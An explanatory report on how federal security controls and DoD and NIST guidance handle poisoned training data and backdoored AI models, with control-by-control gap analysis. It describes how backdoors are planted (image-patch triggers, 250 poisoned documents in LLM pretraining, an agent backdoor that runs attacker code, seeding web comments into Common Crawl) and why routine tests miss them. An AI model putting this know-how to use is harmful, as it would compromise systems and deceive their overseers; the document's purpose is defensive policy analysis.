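# How federal integrity, supply-chain and configuration controls apply to poisoned training data and untrusted AI models

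## What does a federal security authorization check, and where do AI models fit?

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a senior official's formal decision that a United States federal information system may run. The official first reviews evidence about the system's security, and is accountable for the remaining risk. Most of the evidence concerns controls, which are numbered security requirements in Special Publication 800-53, a catalog that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes and revises. Federal law and White House budget office policy require civilian agencies to implement a minimum set of these controls, and the military uses the same catalog.

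NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) contains twenty families of controls, on subjects such as access control, physical protection and incident response. No family deals specifically with machine learning. The catalog was written mainly with software, hardware and networks in mind, and an AI model fits awkwardly among them because its behavior depends on data collected months or years earlier. An attacker can make the model misbehave by altering that data, its labels or the finished model, which security researchers call poisoning. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. Whether an authorization can catch a backdoor depends on what the process examines.

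### The path to an authorization

NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) lists the steps of the process in order: categorize the system, select controls, implement them, assess them, authorize the system, and monitor it from then on.

Suppose an air force unit wants a system that uses engine sensor data to predict which parts will fail. The system's owner first categorizes it by rating the worst harm that could follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability, each as low, moderate or high. Under the civilian rules, a single high rating makes the whole system high-impact. Integrity would probably get the highest rating, because a false prediction could put an unsafe aircraft in the air.

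The system owner next selects one of NIST's three security baselines, which are starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The owner tailors the baseline to the mission and records any deviation in the system's security plan. Owners of national security systems, which are outside NIST's mandatory standards, select controls using Committee on National Security Systems Instruction 1253 (CNSSI 1253). The Department of Defense (DoD) applies that instruction to all its systems, including those that are not national security systems.

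Engineers then implement the controls, though seldom all of them, because a system can inherit protection that someone else operates, such as the locks and guards at its data center. Next, assessors check whether the controls work as intended. NIST requires independent assessors only for the moderate and high baselines, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, only for the high baseline.

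The results go to the authorizing official, whom NIST defines as a senior federal official or executive with the authority to assume responsibility for operating a system "at an acceptable level of risk". The official can grant the ATO, refuse it or attach conditions. DoD's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) allows an official to deploy an AI system even when scans have produced high or critical findings that nobody could fix in time. The official must justify the choice and note the remaining risk in a plan of action and milestones, which is the running list of a system's known weaknesses and the schedule for fixing them.

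An ATO is therefore a judgment about risk, and its quality depends on the authorization package. If the package leaves out a particular danger, the official has not weighed it.

Monitoring continues for as long as the system runs. DoD requires a review of the controls at least once a year, along with regular vulnerability scans. It is also developing a "continuous" ATO, which relies on constant monitoring and active cyber defense.

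### The parts of a control

SI-7, which covers the integrity of software, firmware and information, is a good example. The wording used here comes from release 5.2.0 of the catalog, which NIST issued in August 2025. FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, reproduces that release.

The base text in FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)* requires an organization to employ "integrity verification tools to detect unauthorized changes" to certain software, firmware and information, and to take certain actions when it finds such a change. NIST leaves blanks, called organization-defined parameters, where each organization specifies which software, firmware and information to check and which actions to take.

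What SI-7 covers depends on which files the system owner lists. If the owner of the engine system lists the operating system and the prediction application, assessors will test those files, find that the tool works and record SI-7 as satisfied. The model file may be on the same disk but unlisted, so someone with access could replace it without the tool detecting the change. Adding the model file to the list closes that gap. The tool still won't detect a file that was already bad when the organization accepted it, because no unauthorized change has taken place.

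Enhancements, numbered in parentheses, add to the base control. SI-7(1) sets when the checks run, for example at startup. When a check finds a discrepancy, SI-7(2) calls for automatically notifying named people, and SI-7(5) calls for an automatic response, such as shutting the system down. SI-7(6) requires the organization to use cryptography to detect changes. SI-7(15) calls for cryptographic authentication of listed software or firmware before installation.

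The baselines determine which of these an organization starts with. The low baseline includes no part of SI-7. The moderate baseline includes the base control, SI-7(1), and SI-7(7), which feeds detected changes into incident response. The high baseline adds SI-7(2), SI-7(5) and SI-7(15). NIST set these allocations in 2020 and did not change them in release 5.2.0.

SI-7(6) appears in no baseline. NIST's discussion of SI-7, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-7*, lists cryptographic hashes as one kind of integrity check. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of a file changes. The discussion also lists parity checks and cyclical redundancy checks, which are good at catching accidental corruption but which a deliberate attacker can defeat. A moderate-impact system could therefore formally meet SI-7 with a check too weak to protect against a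 tampered model.

### Three families

Three of the twenty families apply most directly to poisoned data and untrusted models. System and Information Integrity (SI) covers malicious code, monitoring and unauthorized change. (Since autumn 2026, some federal pages have also used "SI" for "Super Intelligence", which is unrelated.) Supply Chain Risk Management (SR) covers suppliers and the origin and authenticity of what they deliver. Configuration Management (CM) covers tracking what a system consists of and approving changes to it.

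The table shortens the release 5.2.0 wording in FedRAMP's SI page, *Supply Chain Risk Management (SR)* and *Configuration Management (CM)*. The last column lists the NIST baselines that contain each control.

| Control | What the organization must do | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| SI-3 Malicious code protection | Scan the system and incoming files for malicious code; block or quarantine it | Low, moderate, high |
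| SI-4 System monitoring | Watch for attacks and unauthorized connections; analyze anomalies | Low, moderate, high |
| SI-7 Software, firmware and information integrity | Detect unauthorized changes to listed items and respond | Moderate, high |
| SI-10 Information input validation | Check that listed inputs are valid | Moderate, high |
| SR-3 Supply chain controls and processes | Find and address weaknesses in the supply chain | Low, moderate, high |
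| SR-4 Provenance | Keep valid records of where listed systems, components and associated data came from | None |
| SR-6 Supplier assessments and reviews | Review the risks that suppliers and their products bring | Moderate, high |
| SR-8 Notification agreements | Agree with suppliers on notice, for example of a compromise | Low, moderate, high |
| SR-11 Component authenticity | Detect counterfeit components, keep them out and report them | Low, moderate, high |
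| CM-2 Baseline configuration | Keep an up-to-date record of the system's approved configuration | Low, moderate, high |
| CM-3 Configuration change control | Review, approve and document changes | Moderate, high |
| CM-4 Impact analyses | Analyze the security effects of a change before making it | Low, moderate, high |
| CM-8 System component inventory | List every component, in as much detail as tracking needs | Low, moderate, high |
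| CM-14 Signed components | Refuse to install listed software or firmware without an approved digital signature | None |

Two of the controls that look most useful against an untrusted model, SR-4 and CM-14, are in none of NIST's baselines. An organization that only follows a baseline will not keep provenance records under SR-4 or check signatures under CM-14. Someone has to add these controls, either by tailoring the baseline or through an overlay, which is a published set of controls adapted to one kind of system. FedRAMP has added CM-14 to Class D, its most extensive baseline for cloud services, and accepts a hash where no signature is available.

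The wording of each control also affects whether it covers AI models and their data. SI-7 covers "information" as well as software, so it applies to a dataset or a model file whichever term is used for them. CM-14 covers only software and firmware, and whether a file of numbers counts as software is debatable. SR-4 is broader than both because it covers data. According to the discussion text in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-4 Mappings*, provenance may also include the people and processes that modify a component or its data. An organization could read that to include the workers who label data.

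CM-8 similarly requires an inventory of all components but lets the organization decide how finely to divide them. One owner might record "prediction application" as a single entry, while another might list the application, model, model version and dataset separately. Only the second owner could later find every system that used a bad dataset.

### How a model is made and who supplies the parts

The training data for the engine system might be years of sensor recordings, each with a label such as "bearing failed within ten flights". Engineers run the recordings through a mathematical function with many adjustable values. A training program compares the output with the label, adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The final values, called weights, determine how the model behaves. No programmer wrote them, and engineers can't tell what the model will do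 by reading them, as they often can with source code.

Developers usually train large models in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses a very large general dataset. A language model, for example, learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. The text itself supplies the right answers, so this stage needs few human labels. In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers train the model further for a particular job on a smaller dataset, often with examples or ratings written by people. They save the resulting weights in a serialized model file. Deployment means loading that file into software that passes inputs to the model and returns its outputs. The owner may later retrain the model on newer data and redeploy it.

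Few agencies do all this themselves, and outsiders can contribute at four points. An agency may buy a dataset or use one gathered from the public web. It may download the pretrained weights of an open-weight model, which anyone can obtain and run, and do only the fine-tuning itself. It may use a hosted third-party model, sending inputs to the supplier's servers and getting answers back. Or it may hire a contractor to label its data.

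The agency can examine different things in each case. It can inspect a purchased dataset, though the millions of records may have come from people it cannot identify. It can hash, scan and test downloaded weights, but the developer usually keeps the data used to train them. With a hosted model, the agency has no file to check, only what it can observe from outside and what the supplier tells it, so it must rely on the SR controls. With a labeling contractor, the agency may own every recording and still depend on the judgment and honesty of workers it has never met.

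DoD's guide lists poisoned datasets and compromised commercial products among the threats of acquiring AI systems, and its appendix matches threats to controls. NIST (2026) has begun similar work in a draft overlay for AI that predicts or classifies.

### "Assess Only": the Defense Department's rule for models

DoD treats a model as a component of a system. Under its July 2025 guide, the infrastructure layer, which consists of the servers or cloud service hosting the model and the security monitoring around them, needs an ATO. The model doesn't need an ATO but goes through Assess Only, a separate procedure that DoD uses for technology below the level of a whole system.

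The work runs on two tracks. One team takes the infrastructure through the ordinary process. Meanwhile the model's developers and cybersecurity staff identify the requirements that apply to the model, tailor the controls and assess the model and its data against them. DoD mentions integrity checks under SI-7, code review and supply-chain controls in this connection. The staff then assemble a body of evidence, which should include:

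- the source from which the organization acquired the model, and its training background
- a software bill of materials, which is a list of the software components inside a product
- records of changes
- the results of scans and tests

This evidence becomes part of the infrastructure's authorization package. A security control assessor reviews the whole package, and the authorizing official makes a single decision about the system.

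The rule is the same for an on-premises server, a commercial or hybrid cloud, and a weapon system. If a small device in the field went through Assess Only itself, the model's evidence goes into the package that already holds the device's evidence. The environment where developers train a model also needs an authorization. Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new ATO, but the authorizing official makes the final decision, and a change in the system's risk should prompt a new ATO.

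There is a practical case for having one official assess both the model and the system that runs it. A model does nothing until a system runs it, and the harm it can do depends on what that system connects to and controls. Teams can also reuse a model and its evidence in another system without starting over.

The weak point is the evidence, because DoD acknowledges that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to what is sufficient. It tells developers to work out with the authorizing official what each checkpoint must verify. The guide is also largely advisory. DoD's component organizations may implement the requirements in their own way, within existing policy, and choose which suggested controls are appropriate and feasible. Two officials could therefore reasonably ask for quite different evidence about the same downloaded model.

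The guide also separates security from performance. Authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. This division is sensible for most defects, but a backdoor is a security compromise that appears only as a performance problem, as wrong output on inputs the testers may never have tried. A backdoored engine model would still predict failures correctly on every other input, and its test results would enter the package as evidence in its favor.

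## How does data poisoning work, and how much poisoned data is enough?

A backdoored model can score well on its tests because it learns the backdoor through ordinary training, alongside the true patterns in the data. If some of the training examples contain a false but consistent pattern, learning it reduces error, just as learning the true ones does.

An attacker could poison a classifier that identifies vehicles in aerial photographs by adding a small yellow square to some training photographs of armored vehicles and labeling them "civilian truck". On the clean photographs, the training program reduces error by linking a vehicle's shape to the correct label. On the altered ones, a prediction based on shape counts as an error, but the square always matches the label, so the program gives the square more influence over the output. The clean photographs do little to reverse that change because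 they don't contain the square. The finished model identifies armored vehicles correctly unless they carry a yellow square, in which case it labels them civilian trucks.

Testing with clean photographs measures only how well the model recognizes shapes. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) describes simple classifiers mathematically, with one quantity governing accuracy on clean inputs and another governing how often the trigger works. The predicted effects also appear in ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier.

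### Types of poisoning

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by NIST as AI 100-2 E2025, provides a standard vocabulary for these attacks. It classifies them by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker can alter, and gives each type an identifier. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance, but it has some standing in the work on controls. As of January 2026, it was the only publication listed on NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems COSAiS* (2025), the web page of the project that is adapting the control catalog to AI.

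| Type | NIST identifier | What the attacker alters | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Training examples or labels | Worse on inputs in general |
| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | Training examples or labels | Wrong on a few chosen inputs |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Training examples, and later the inputs that carry the trigger | Wrong when the trigger is present |
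| Clean-label poisoning | NISTAML.012 | Training inputs, with labels left correct | General or targeted errors |
| Clean-label backdoor | NISTAML.021 | Training inputs, with labels left correct | Wrong when the trigger is present |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011, .026 and .051 | The weights or other parts of the model | Any of the above |

Model poisoning has three identifiers because NIST files it separately under loss of availability (.011), loss of integrity (.026) and supply-chain attacks (.051).

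Availability poisoning is the easiest type to notice because it lowers the model's overall performance, which standard measures such as accuracy usually reveal. Targeted poisoning changes the output on too few inputs to affect those measures much, and Vassilev and colleagues describe it as notoriously hard to defend against.

An attacker who controls the labels can mislabel some examples. A reviewer who compares each example with its label may catch this, but the same review fails against a clean-label attack, in which every label is correct and the attacker has subtly changed only the inputs. Malware detection is well suited to this attack because anyone can submit a file to a threat-sharing service, where antivirus tools then label it. However, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors that use wrong labels.

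Model poisoning may leave no bad training data to find. An attacker can alter a finished model or publish a pretrained one that already contains a backdoor. Some of these backdoors persist through fine-tuning, so an agency that fine-tunes downloaded weights on carefully checked data may still deploy a model with a backdoor.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

Researchers first demonstrated backdoor poisoning on image classifiers, the models that matter most for military sensing. In 2017, according to Vassilev and colleagues, a team added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the team had chosen. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

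Later triggers are harder to spot. Researchers have hidden them in the image data with steganography, used natural-looking reflections, and varied their position so that the model responds to them anywhere in the picture. One group poisoned facial recognition systems to respond to physical objects, including sunglasses and earrings. A physical trigger works when someone brings it into the camera's view, so the attacker doesn't need access to the camera or the network. On a battlefield, the trigger could be a marking on a vehicle.

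The NIST taxonomy groups lidar, synthetic aperture radar, infrared and hyperspectral data with images. That is a reason to expect similar attacks on those sensors, but not proof that any particular attack works on them, because a patch that shows up in a photograph may not show up in a radar return.

Fine-tuning does not dependably remove backdoors from image models either. Researchers have designed "latent" backdoors that survive when a developer retrains the last few layers of a network on clean data. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. It is hidden in a pretrained vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers for other models to use. Testing the encoder only as downloaded, before fine-tuning, would be a poor check against such an attack.

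### The 250-document result

The best evidence on how much poisoned data is enough comes from language models. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford and ETH Zurich.

The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Developers generally give larger models more data, and the team followed a common rule of about 20 tokens per weight. It also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double that amount, to separate the effect of dataset size from that of model size.

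Earlier research assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in these experiments. Planting that much text would be a large operation, and because bigger models are trained on more data, the assumption suggested that they were safer.

The team instead fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500 and scattered them at random through the data. Each document opened with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The documents were meant to create a denial-of-service backdoor, which makes the model produce gibberish when the trigger appears but write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this backdoor because they could measure it during pretraining, without fine-tuning.

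The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. Gibberish has very high perplexity. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the average perplexity per token. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. At the standard ratio, the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra clean data did not protect them. The backdoor also took hold at similar stages of training across model sizes, after a similar number of poisoned documents.

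The team's partial explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. The rarity of the trigger probably matters too, since additional clean text that never contains the trigger does little to make the model unlearn the response.

A second experiment tested a different backdoor, which made Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights, switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. The researchers resumed training from a saved midpoint and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The attack was somewhat less efficient when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples processed in one training step.

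A related Pythia model, poisoned near the end of pretraining, had accuracy within one percentage point of the clean model's on eight standard benchmarks, so ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning.

### Why a percentage limit fails

The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. Dividing that total by the size of the dataset gives the poisoned share. The last column below shows what would happen if an agency accepted any dataset with at most 0.001% poisoned tokens.

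| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents a 0.001% limit would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.0070% | 36 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00030% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

The limit is strict enough for the smallest datasets, where it allows fewer than the 100 poisoned documents that failed, but for the largest dataset it allows six times the number that succeeded. Under the same rule, the agency would therefore lose its protection as the dataset grew.

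Random spot checks are also unlikely to find so few poisoned documents. If inspectors divided the 260-billion-token dataset into 1,680-token passages and read 10,000 of them at random, they would have less than a 2% chance of finding even one of the 250 poisoned documents.

An absolute limit makes more sense than a percentage, but it is hard to enforce. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents, a filter that removes 90% of them still leaves 250. A filter also needs some sign of poisoning to look for, and *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) identifies conditions in which backdoor poisoning works without leaving the statistical signature that some detection methods rely on. It is also not safe to base a rule on 250, because the team did not test any number between 100 and 250, and other backdoors may need fewer documents or more.

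### Smaller datasets and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage an agency is most likely to carry out itself. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger phrase followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

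They also poisoned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. The language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The team fitted a formula to these results:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

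ASR is the attack success rate on a scale from 0 to 1, n is the total number of examples, and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate by only about five. The researchers caution that many formulas could fit the same data, so the nearly flat trend is more reliable than the exact numbers.

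Training settings had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the weights. Raising it from the lowest to the highest setting tested cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first, enough clean fine-tuning afterward reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

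One person could write fifty to ninety examples in a few days, and fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors. The team notes, though, that researchers have studied the practical feasibility of poisoning fine-tuning data less than that of poisoning pretraining data.

### Does the result hold for more serious attacks?

An attacker would probably want something more useful than gibberish on command, such as leaked data or a missed target, and would need the backdoor to survive the training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. Souly and colleagues name both points as limits of their work. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. It argues that the result makes large-scale poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250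 documents could plant a complex data-theft policy in a frontier model. The experiments also covered only language models, so they don't support applying the figure of 250 to an image classifier.

In the team's own tests, the backdoors did not persist well through further training. When the team trained its poisoned Pythia models to answer German questions in English, the backdoor almost vanished. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened it. But this training targeted the exact behavior that the backdoor produced, and a defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't target it as precisely.

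*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result. The researchers trained language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a program the attacker chooses.

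In the largest model, the trigger worked on 92.7% of test prompts after all the clean training. A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker's involvement. A rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to plant in text the agent reads worked on only 10.5% of prompts.

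Routine tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The poisoned agents never issued the malicious command on ordinary command-line test prompts.

These headline results used far more than 250 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, using the weaker symbol trigger and a single training run for each amount. The success rate fell from 20.0% of prompts with 0.1% poisoned data to 1.4% with 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250-document attack, but produced a much weaker backdoor. The harder behavior, the subsequent training or the choice of trigger could each explain the difference, and the experiment does not separate them.

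It is also unclear how a model's size affects its vulnerability. In this study, larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest, although all had trained on the same number of tokens. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned models of up to 1.3 billion weights to favor one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus. By contrast, their larger models retained less of the effect after clean fine-tuning: about 40% remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest.

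The two studies planted different behaviors. The company preference had no trigger and could influence any answer on the subject, so ordinary fine-tuning may have had more opportunity to correct it. The clean data may not cover a response tied to a specific trigger. Neither study tested that explanation, and neither trained a model close in size to today's leading systems.

### Can an attacker reach the training data?

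An attacker also has to get the poisoned text into the dataset. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds of doing this through comments on public web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and simulated the attack on saved copies of pages rather than on live sites.

About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. At these rates, about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a dataset. The researchers consider that feasible with automated posting. Their estimate uses only one set of public filters, and some websites may block automated comments in ways that a saved page does not show. Attackers can also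 poison a dataset in other ways, such as buying expired web domains that it still points to.

All the experiments described so far took place under laboratory conditions, with researchers poisoning their own models or working on simulated inputs. Confirmed incidents look different. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training, but they describe three real cases:

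- In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's Tay chatbot through their conversations with it, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails in an effort to corrupt Gmail's spam filter so that it would let other malicious messages through.
- Someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform, which caused the VirusTotal threat-intelligence service to misclassify that family.

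In all three cases, attackers fed bad data to a system that was already in use and kept learning from new inputs. None involved a backdoor planted before release, but an incident list is a poor guide to how common those are, because a backdoor causes no visible failure until someone uses the trigger. Any agency that retrains a model on data from the field could be attacked in the same way. The engine-failure model would be exposed if an adversary could influence the sensor records or maintenance reports used to train its next version.

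## Which controls have official guides assigned to poisoning and supply-chain threats?

DoD, NIST and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, have each matched threats against AI to controls in NIST's catalog. The owner of the engine-failure model can use these mappings to help work out which controls bear on poisoned training data. DoD's mapping is complete but largely advisory, NIST's is still an outline, and MITRE's carries a notice that it does not represent an official government position. The three differ a good deal, even on a simple threat like a dataset already poisoned when the agency bought it.

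### The Defense Department's tables

DoD issued the first version of its tailoring guide in July 2024. The most significant change in version 2, dated July 14, 2025, was a set of controls for models. Tables in an appendix now have two columns showing whether each control applies to the infrastructure layer or to AI models, a split that matches the Assess Only rule. Data has no column of its own, but DoD describes a model as an algorithm and a dataset, so a purchased dataset belongs in the model column.

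The tables list threats and controls separately for each stage of a system's life. At the design stage, the threat is an adversary who compromises the supply chain for hardware, data, software or the model. At the development stage, an attacker might add records to the training set, change its inputs and labels, or tamper with the learning process. The deployment stage has 23 threats, including continued training after deployment.

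DoD does not connect individual threats to individual controls. For the development stage, it lists four threats and about 200 controls and enhancements without indicating which ones should stop poisoning. The list includes 28 from the CM family, 22 from SI and one from SR.

The table below shows where DoD placed the controls most relevant to poisoned data and untrusted models.

| Control | Design | Development | Deployment |
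|---|---|---|---|
| SR-3 Supply chain controls and processes | Model | — | — |
| SR-4 Provenance | Model | — | — |
| SR-6 Supplier assessments and reviews | Both | — | — |
| SR-8 Notification agreements | — | Both | — |
| SR-9 Tamper resistance and detection | Model | — | — |
| SR-11 Component authenticity | — | — | — |
| SI-3 Malicious code protection | — | — | Both |
| SI-4 System monitoring | — | Both | Both |
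| SI-7 Integrity | — | Both | — |
| SI-7(6) Cryptographic protection | — | Infrastructure | — |
| SI-7(15) Code authentication | — | Model | — |
| SI-10 Information input validation | — | — | Both |
| CM-2 Baseline configuration | — | Both | Both |
| CM-3 Configuration change control | — | Both | — |
| CM-4 Impact analyses | — | Model | — |
| CM-8 System component inventory | — | Model | Both |
| CM-14 Signed components | — | — | — |

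Some of these placements are hard to reconcile with how poisoning works. Training data enters the system during development, but the tables list SI-10, which validates inputs, and SI-3, which scans incoming files, only under deployment. An owner who followed the tables literally would validate the sensor readings that reach the finished engine model but not the recordings used to train it.

DoD limits SR-4, the provenance control, to the design stage. Recording a dataset's origin then makes sense because that is when an agency chooses its suppliers. But engineers later clean the data, merge it with other data and correct its labels, and someone has to record those changes too. DoD also limits SR-4(3), which validates that a component is genuine and unaltered, to the design stage. It assigns SR-6(1), the testing and analysis part of a supplier review, to the infrastructure and not to models.

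DoD's treatment of SI-7 is also uneven. For models, it lists the enhancements on integrity checks, SI-7(1), and automated responses, SI-7(5), but it lists the cryptographic enhancement, SI-7(6), only for infrastructure. DoD partly closes this gap by assigning models code authentication under SI-7(15) and cryptographic protection of stored information under SC-28(1). A model can also inherit protection from the infrastructure that hosts it. An assessor could reasonably accept these protections in combination, but the owner would have to assemble them.

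The largest gap is at deployment. DoD lists data poisoning as a threat to deployed models and recognizes that some keep learning in operation, but its deployment table omits SI-7, CM-3, CM-4 and the whole SR family. The table does include RA-3(1), a supply-chain risk assessment that DoD assigns to models at all three stages. It makes sense to keep applying the development controls to a system that retrains in the field, but DoD does not say so explicitly.

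DoD doesn't explain the placements, and it calls the appendix a reasonable starting point rather than a complete analysis. If CNSSI 1253 requires a control for a system, the owner must still implement it or document a deviation, even if the appendix omits it. Omissions matter most for controls that the system's baseline also leaves out, because then nothing prompts the owner to add them.

### NIST's overlay project

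NIST began a similar effort in August 2025, when it released a concept paper proposing a series of overlays for AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five situations that the series will cover: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST says that using the overlays will be voluntary and wants them to focus on controls that need special implementation for AI.

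Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, used model poisoning to demonstrate the method. They matched it to eleven controls, including CM-2, CM-3, SI-3, SI-4, SI-7, SI-10 and SR-3. An organization would then compare such a list with its existing controls to find gaps. The presenters labeled the list "notional", so it is an illustration of NIST's approach, not a recommended control set.

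In January 2026, NIST published an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay. One of its two use cases is nearly the same as the engine system. In that case, a model analyzes sensor data to predict failures, generates work orders, and is updated from the maintenance the equipment turned out to need. The other use case is a model that screens job applicants' résumés. NIST assumes the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline.

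The outline contains draft guidance for eleven controls and enhancements. The six below are most relevant to poisoned data. The last column lists the attacks NIST associates with each one, using the identifiers from its attack taxonomy.

| Control | Draft guidance, shortened | Attacks cited |
|---|---|---|
| CM-2 Baseline configuration | Include the AI software, model settings, and data and pipeline configurations | Targeted poisoning (.024), model poisoning (.026) |
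| CM-4 Impact analyses | Analyze how changes to software or the data pipeline affect the model's behavior | Evasion (.022) |
| SI-3(8) Detect unauthorized commands | Check incoming data for system commands | Model poisoning (.026) |
| SI-4(2) Automated real-time analysis | Track activity involving training data and algorithms; identify attempts to subvert the model | Model extraction (.031) |
| SA-11(2) Threat modeling and vulnerability analyses | Track weaknesses in the model, datasets and development tools | Availability poisoning (.013), evasion (.022), supply-chain attacks (.05, .051) |
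| SA-15(1) Quality metrics | Set measures that can include trust in the training data; do not deploy models that fall short | Evasion (.022) |

Some of the matches look loose because evasion (crafting an input that fools a finished model) and extraction (copying a model by querying it) are not poisoning. For instance, the draft text for SI-4(2) mentions poisoning and evasion, but the only attack cited is extraction.

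The other five items with draft guidance are AC-6, RA-5, SA-15(8), SC-5(3) and SC-7(10). AC-6 limits each user and program to the access it needs, which would help against an attacker trying to reach the training data. NIST suggests giving each training pipeline its own identity and restricting service accounts to particular datasets.

Another 48 controls and enhancements appear only by name in a list of candidates. Several of them directly concern where a dataset came from or whether it was altered: SI-7, CM-3, SR-4, SR-11 and SI-10(5), which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats.

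No SR control has draft guidance. NIST's January list of candidates omits SR-3, CM-8 and CM-14, although Pillitteri and Vassilev had included SR-3 in their example. NIST may have left out SR-3 and CM-8 because the moderate baseline already contains them, but that baseline also contains SI-7 and CM-3, which NIST did list. NIST says the list is incomplete.

None of the draft entries cites backdoor poisoning (.023) or its clean-label form (.021). The identifiers for model poisoning could cover a backdoor inserted directly into the weights, but not one planted through the training data. NIST is aware of the threat, since Pillitteri and Vassilev named backdoor poisoning among the risks of generative AI. The gap may therefore exist because so little of the overlay has been written.

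### The overlay schedule and the new name

The first overlay is late. NIST aimed to issue a public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, but the January outline moved the target to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June 2026.

NIST plans five volumes. NISTIR 8605 will explain the method, and volumes 8605A to 8605D will cover predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers, and agents, in that order. NIST planned to release further drafts through 2026 and 2027, and intends to finalize the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

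As of October 20, 2026, the newest item on NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was the January outline. The page did not list the public draft of the predictive AI overlay, nearly four months after the draft's revised target date.

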